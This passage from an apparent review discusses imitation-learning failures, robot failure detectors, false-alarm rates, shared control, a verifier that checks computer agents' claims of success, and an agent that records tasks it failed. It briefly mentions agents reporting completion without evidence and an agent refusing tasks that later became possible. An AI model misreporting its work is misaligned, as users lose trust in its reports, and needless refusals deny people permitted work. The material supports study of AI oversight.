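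Dai and colleagues state this for any correlation between the inputs, but the argument holds only if the relationship is exact. If the gap between cup and bowl varies a little, the regression can separate them, though imprecise demonstrations make this hard. At a correlation of 0.99, estimating the cup's weight to the same precision takes about 50 times as many demonstrations as with no correlation. They also claim that the data needed grows exponentially with the number of features, but this doesn't seem to follow from their formulas. In their linear model, the total squared error of the weights is proportional to the number of features divided by the number of samples, so twice as many features need about twice as much data for the same error.

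Their remedy has four steps:

1. The teacher sticks small printed markers on the objects that matter, and a camera tracks their positions.
2. While steering the robot through the task with a joystick, the teacher says things like "pick up the cup". Software finds the named objects in the video.
3. The software blanks out the rest of each picture and trains a policy on what remains. An extra term in the loss makes part of the network reproduce the markers' positions.
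4. A second network learns to extract the same features from the full pictures, so the robot needs neither markers nor speech afterwards.

In simulation, a robot arm learned to pick up a red block from demonstrations with the block on the left or right of a table. After 120 demonstrations, the method almost always picked it up from the centre too, whereas five other methods succeeded less than 20% of the time. Part of this advantage probably comes from extra data, because the method also trained on pictures of randomly arranged scenes that marked the block's position but included no demonstrated actions.

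The user study made a fairer comparison because it fixed the teaching time. Ten students each taught a real robot to put a cup under a coffee machine, spending five minutes teaching with markers and speech and five minutes teaching by demonstration alone. They averaged about 9 demonstrations with the markers and 11 without. The robot succeeded more than 77% of the time with the markers and about 40% without.

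Dai and colleagues pooled the students' demonstrations and trained on a random sample, so the result doesn't show how many individual teachers would have succeeded. Eight of the ten students had worked with robots before. The cup always started in the same place, yet the plain policy failed to pick it up in 48% of trials, compared with 15% for the other policy. Some of the gain may therefore come from more precise gripping rather than from ignoring the wrong objects. The students rated markers and speech as intuitive, but the researchers didn't ask them to decide when to rely on the robot.

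Dai and colleagues acknowledge that teachers can also forget an object or mention an irrelevant one. The bookkeeper's five invoices are all small, so she has little reason to point at the amount. Even if she did, the agent would learn that amounts matter but not that the limit is €1,000.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, try to spare teachers this work. They extend the method of de Haan and colleagues, which trains one policy with random features hidden and then looks for the set of features that performs best. They prove that the features needn't be independent, so the method can work with features from an ordinary image network. In simulation, a two-armed robot learned to pass a red cube from one hand to the other with six other cubes on the table. When those six cubes were removed, an ordinary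 policy's performance fell sharply, while theirs fell much less.

The method saves the teacher's time but needs trial situations that reveal which features matter. If the trials used only stationery invoices, hiding the amount would do no harm, so the search could discard the one feature the agent needs for the roof.

### Detecting a failing run

Once a system is in use, a separate program can monitor it for signs that a run is failing. Two detectors from 2025 do this for robots. FAIL-Detect, which Xu and colleagues describe in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, learns what normal operation looks like from successful runs and gives a high score to anything unusual. SAFE uses the internal activity of a vision-language-action model and learns from both successes and failures. It is designed to recognise failures even on tasks it hasn't seen.

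Both use a statistical method called conformal prediction to set the threshold for raising an alarm. In a simple version, engineers collect 99 successful runs, note the highest score in each, and set the threshold at the 90th of these scores in ascending order. If another successful run of the same kind is added, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible places in that order, so the chance that it exceeds the threshold is at most 10%.

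That limits false alarms only while new runs resemble the old ones, and it doesn't limit missed failures. The roofing invoice would probably look unusual enough to set off an alarm, which is what the bookkeeper needs, but an invoice from a new stationery supplier might also set one off.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that 2% of runs fail, and that a detector catches 90% of failures but also flags 10% of good runs. In 1,000 runs there are 20 failures, of which it catches 18. It also flags 98 of the 980 good runs. The share of alarms that are real is

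$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.02}{0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.98} = \frac{18}{116} \approx 16\%.$$

The detector is the same in every row of the next table, and only the system it watches changes.

| Failures per 1,000 runs | Alarms per 1,000 runs | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 260 | 69% |
| 20 | 116 | 16% |
| 5 | 104 | 4% |

As developers improve a policy, a detector's alarms become less likely to be real unless the detector improves too. If 2% of runs fail, the detector can flag only about 1.8% of good runs for half its alarms to be real.

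Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, describe why operators learn to ignore alarms like these or switch them off. Designers worry most about missing a dangerous event, so they make the alarm sensitive. Because the event is rare, most alarms are then false. Parasuraman and Riley therefore want designers to consider how rare the event is when they choose the threshold.

Switching off an alarm is under-reliance on the detector, but it can lead to over-reliance on the system the detector monitored. Without the alarm, the user has no signal to separate the 18 failures from the other runs, and may accept every run.

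This can be a mistake even when five alarms in six are false. If each check takes two minutes, checking the 116 alarms takes just under four hours and reveals 18 failures. Checking all 1,000 runs takes over 33 hours and reveals only two more, both among the 884 runs without an alarm. But the user never sees these figures. She is interrupted repeatedly, mostly by false alarms, and each one gives her more reason to dismiss the next.

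Requiring two detectors to agree would help if their mistakes were independent. With the same rates as before, they would catch about 16 of the 20 failures and flag only 10 good runs, so 62% of alarms would be real. However, two detectors trained on the same recordings probably flag the same things as unusual.

### Helping less when no known goal fits

A system can respond to its own uncertainty without interrupting anyone. In shared control, a person steers a robot arm while software guesses the person's goal from a list and adds its own commands. This works well if the list includes the person's goal. Otherwise, the software may pull the arm towards the wrong place, and the person has to steer against it.

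Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, found that the probability of the best-fitting goal is a poor guide to how much to help. Bayes' rule compares only the listed goals, so a goal that explains the steering badly can get a probability near 100% if the others explain it even worse. They use $\beta$ instead, the warning signal from Bobu and colleagues' coffee-cup study, which measures how well a goal explains the person's movements by itself. For each goal, the estimate is

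$$\hat\beta = \frac{tk}{2(\lambda + \text{extra cost})},$$

where $t$ is the number of steps so far, $k$ is how many numbers make up each command, and $\lambda$ is a constant. The extra cost is how much worse the person's path is than the best path to that goal. The software then gives the person's command a weight of $\min(1, 1/\hat\beta)$ and its own command the rest.

Suppose 10 steps have passed, with 7 numbers per command. If $\lambda$ and the extra cost add up to 5, $\hat\beta$ is 7 and the person's command gets a weight of about 14%. If they add up to 70, $\hat\beta$ is 0.5 and the person has full control. When $\hat\beta$ is low for every goal, the software can also ask for demonstrations of the new task and add that task to the list.

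Eleven people tried this with a keyboard and a simulated arm. Ten were men, and most had a technical background. They moved the arm to a goal that was already in the software, moved it to another that wasn't, and poured from a cup at an unknown place.

- With the known goal, the method did about as well as an older way of sharing control, and both needed less effort than steering alone.
- With the unknown tasks, people made smaller errors and pressed fewer keys than with the older method. Their results were about the same as with no help, because the software had stepped back.
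- After five demonstrations of each new task, the software's help reduced effort again. It didn't make movements to the new goal more accurate.

Tests of such systems can easily mislead. In the pouring task, smoother movements counted as more efficient, and the older method produced smoother movements. Zurek and colleagues suspect that this was because it held people at the wrong goal, where they couldn't pour.

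In the unknown tasks, people gave low scores for understanding and usefulness to every version except the one that had learned from their demonstrations. The software was right to step back, but people still rated it poorly, and a user who mostly faces such tasks may see no reason to keep it. The study doesn't show whether users would abandon it, because participants couldn't switch the help off.

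The method can also mistake a very clumsy operator for someone with a new goal, as Zurek and colleagues point out. It might also make the opposite mistake and miss an unknown goal that lies directly behind a known one. The first part of the path would fit the known goal perfectly, so the software would help with high confidence in that goal until the person tried to move past it.

### Checking what a computer agent did

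Users of a computer agent often see only a message that the task is done. In *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a verifier that looks for evidence that the task was done after the agent has finished. It first inspects the application, then turns the user's instruction into a list of requirements, such as "the note exists" and "the note contains this text". It checks each requirement with screenshots or by reading files and databases.

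The verifier can use the agent's own claim of success to decide where to look, but never as proof. It marks a requirement as met if stored data confirms it, unmet if two separate checks contradict it, and unknown otherwise. The run fails if any requirement is unmet. If none is unmet but an essential one is unknown, the verifier abstains.

Sun and colleagues tested it on phone tasks (AndroidWorld), desktop tasks (OSWorld) and scientific software (ScienceBoard), using each benchmark's official checker as the standard. They compared it with a language model that judged each run in a single call from the instruction and the final screenshot.

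| Tasks | Runs the verifier decided | Correct when it decided | Failed runs it passed | Failed runs the single call passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 82% | 95.1% | 7.7% | 15.4% |
| OSWorld | 78% | 88.7% | 13.9% | 27.9% |
| ScienceBoard | 70% | 91.6% | 5.4% | 24.8% |

Access to evidence explains much of this. In AndroidWorld, the verifier reached a verdict on 45% of the runs when it could see only the screen, and on 82% when it could also check files and databases. The extra access did not lead it to accept any more failed runs as successes.

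The official checkers also make mistakes. On OSWorld, the verifier passed 28 runs that the official checker had marked as failed, and Sun and colleagues estimate that about 18 of them had in fact succeeded. If so, 93% of the runs the verifier passed were real successes, rather than 80%. But this correction covers only the passed runs that the checker marked as failed, and the checker may also have wrongly marked some of the others as successful.

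Recordings are harder to check because the verifier can't look up anything they left out. It can still leave a requirement unknown, but the published scores count a model's first impression of the recording as the verdict when the evidence didn't settle a case. This happened in 23% of the recordings from WebArena, a set of web tasks. The verifier's advantage on WebArena was small, with 82.7% of verdicts correct compared with 81.3% for the best rival.

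A person who used the verifier would have to check only the 18% to 30% of runs on which it abstains. But the verifier is slow, taking 97 seconds per run on the phone tasks, and Sun and colleagues say it suits selecting training data better than interactive use.

More importantly, the verifier takes its requirements from the instruction, and its prompts forbid it to add others. If the bookkeeper's instruction is to code and approve the roofing invoice, the verifier can confirm that the agent did so, but nothing directs it to check for the director's signature. The method is useful for catching an agent that fails to do what she asked, but it can't catch an omission in the request itself.

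### Recording what an agent can't do

An agent can also learn which tasks it can't do before users give it work. In *OSExpert* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an agent explores a program's menus and buttons by itself, one branch at a time. After each action, a feedback module checks whether the agent has finished a function, needs to continue or has made an error. The agent saves successful procedures as skills. If it still fails after a limited number of attempts, it saves the failure too. When a user's request later matches a skill marked as failed, the agent stops early and reports an error instead of trying repeatedly.

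This method needs no demonstrations and, in the experiments, no human editing of the skills. On long tasks, the agent succeeded about 30% of the time, whereas existing agents succeeded at most about 10% of the time. Liu and colleagues also report that it closed about 80% of the speed gap between agents and human experts. These gains come from the whole system, which includes the saved skills and a faster planner, so they can't be credited to the early stopping.

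For users, an early error report is probably better than a long wait followed by a wrong result. But an update to the program might make a failed skill possible while the agent still refuses to try it, and every unnecessary refusal gives the user a reason to stop asking. The record also contains only failures that the feedback module noticed. And because it covers only what the agent is able to do, it would not stop the agent from wrongly approving the roofing invoice.

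### Corrections from a person who takes over

Some errors will get past all of these checks. In human-gated DAgger, a person watches the policy run, takes control when it seems to be going wrong, and hands control back afterwards. The software adds the corrections to the training data. Unlike in the original DAgger, the person controls the machine while correcting it.

In the table-leg experiment by Zeng and colleagues, corrections fixed missed insertions but not repeated alignment. The experiment also shows how much work corrections take. The researchers ran three rounds of 40 corrections for each combination of two kinds of demonstrator and five settings of how often the policy looked. A person had to mark the moment to step in for each of the 1,200 corrections. The researchers tried only five settings because of the work involved. For a single policy, they added 120 corrections to the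 200 original demonstrations.

They also had the advantage of marking the moment after seeing the run fail, and the simulator could go back to it. Most users have to notice the problem in time, which people in Wang and colleagues' shape-sorting study didn't always do. In a system that learns from corrections, over-reliance would affect more than the current task, because the policy would get no corrections for the mistakes its user tends to overlook.

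In 2025 Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0, described $\pi^*_{0.6}$, a model that combines corrections with reinforcement learning. It learns from demonstrations, from people's corrections and from its own successful and failed runs. A second network estimates how well a run is going, and the policy learns to prefer actions that turned out better than expected. The company reports that this more than doubled the amount of work done on some of its hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. The company produced these figures for its own robots, and they measure output rather than what users accepted.

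### Learning to recover without more human help

Human time limits how many corrections a developer can collect. Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025), in *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*, try to teach recovery without asking people for anything beyond the original demonstrations. Their method, SAILOR, first trains an ordinary policy by behaviour cloning and lets it practise. It then trains two more networks on the demonstrations and the practice runs. A world model predicts what an action will lead to, and a reward model $r$ gives high scores to situations like the expert's and low scores to situations like the policy's own. Apart from a term that keeps training stable, the reward model minimises

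$$L(r) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[r(z)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[r(z)],$$

where $z$ is the world model's summary of a situation.

In use, the policy proposes its next eight actions. The software tries many small changes to this plan inside the world model, picks those that score best, carries out the first action and plans again. It also periodically trains the original policy on the corrected actions, so that the policy needs less correction later. This resembles DAgger, with the search replacing the human expert.

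Jain and colleagues tested SAILOR on 12 simulated tasks, such as opening a door or stacking blocks, with different numbers of demonstrations. On every task, it did better than a cloned policy trained on the same demonstrations. The cloned policy still did worse when given five to ten times as many demonstrations, and its performance levelled off after about 100. This fits the kart and Mario experiments, in which cloned policies did poorly because their demonstrations lacked examples of recovering from mistakes.

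The comparison isn't quite equal, because SAILOR also practises and the cloned policy doesn't. Failures during practice do little harm in a simulator, but on a real robot or in a real accounting system, each one could break something or make a mistaken payment. Another method that practised without a world model did worse than SAILOR even with five times as much practice, so the world model seems to make practice more efficient.

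Searching harder for a high-scoring plan can also reduce success if the score is wrong. Jain and colleagues increased the number of plans tried from 256 to 2,048 and saw no drop in success. This is reassuring for tasks where resembling the expert means doing the right thing, but for the roofing invoice it doesn't. The expert's situations all end with an approved invoice coded as office supplies, so a search for similar situations could bring the agent back to the wrong result whenever it strayed.

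### What the tests measured

The table leaves out the demonstration-sufficiency test, the run-time detectors and the Physical Intelligence model.

| Test | Users taking part | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | 10 | The robot's success, and ratings of how easy teaching was |
| Chen and colleagues | None | The robot's success |
| Zurek and colleagues | 11 | Error, effort, smoothness, and ratings of the help |
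| Sun and colleagues | None | Agreement with official checkers or human labels |
| Liu and colleagues | None | Success and time taken |
| Zeng and colleagues | None | The robot's success |
| Jain and colleagues | None | The robot's success |

None of these tests measured reliance. Two of them involved users, 21 people in total, but neither let users choose whether to accept or reject what the system did. The ratings of help in Zurek and colleagues' study are the closest measure, but a person can find help useful and still accept too much of it.

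Correcting an agent's learned errors can change how carefully people check its work. Suppose an agent makes 10 mistakes in 100 tasks and its user catches half of them, so 5 get through. A better training method cuts the mistakes to 6, but the user relaxes and catches only one in ten. Then 5.4 mistakes get through on average, slightly more than before, although the agent's success rate has risen from 90% to 94%.

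It is unclear from existing evidence whether users would relax that much. Wang and colleagues found that people watched a competent robot more closely than an incompetent one, whereas the testers in Anthropic's coding study caught fewer dangerous commands after a long series of harmless ones. People in the robot study expected to be paid for good results, which may have kept them alert. Either way, a developer who reports only the agent's success rate would count the change from 90% to 94% as an improvement.
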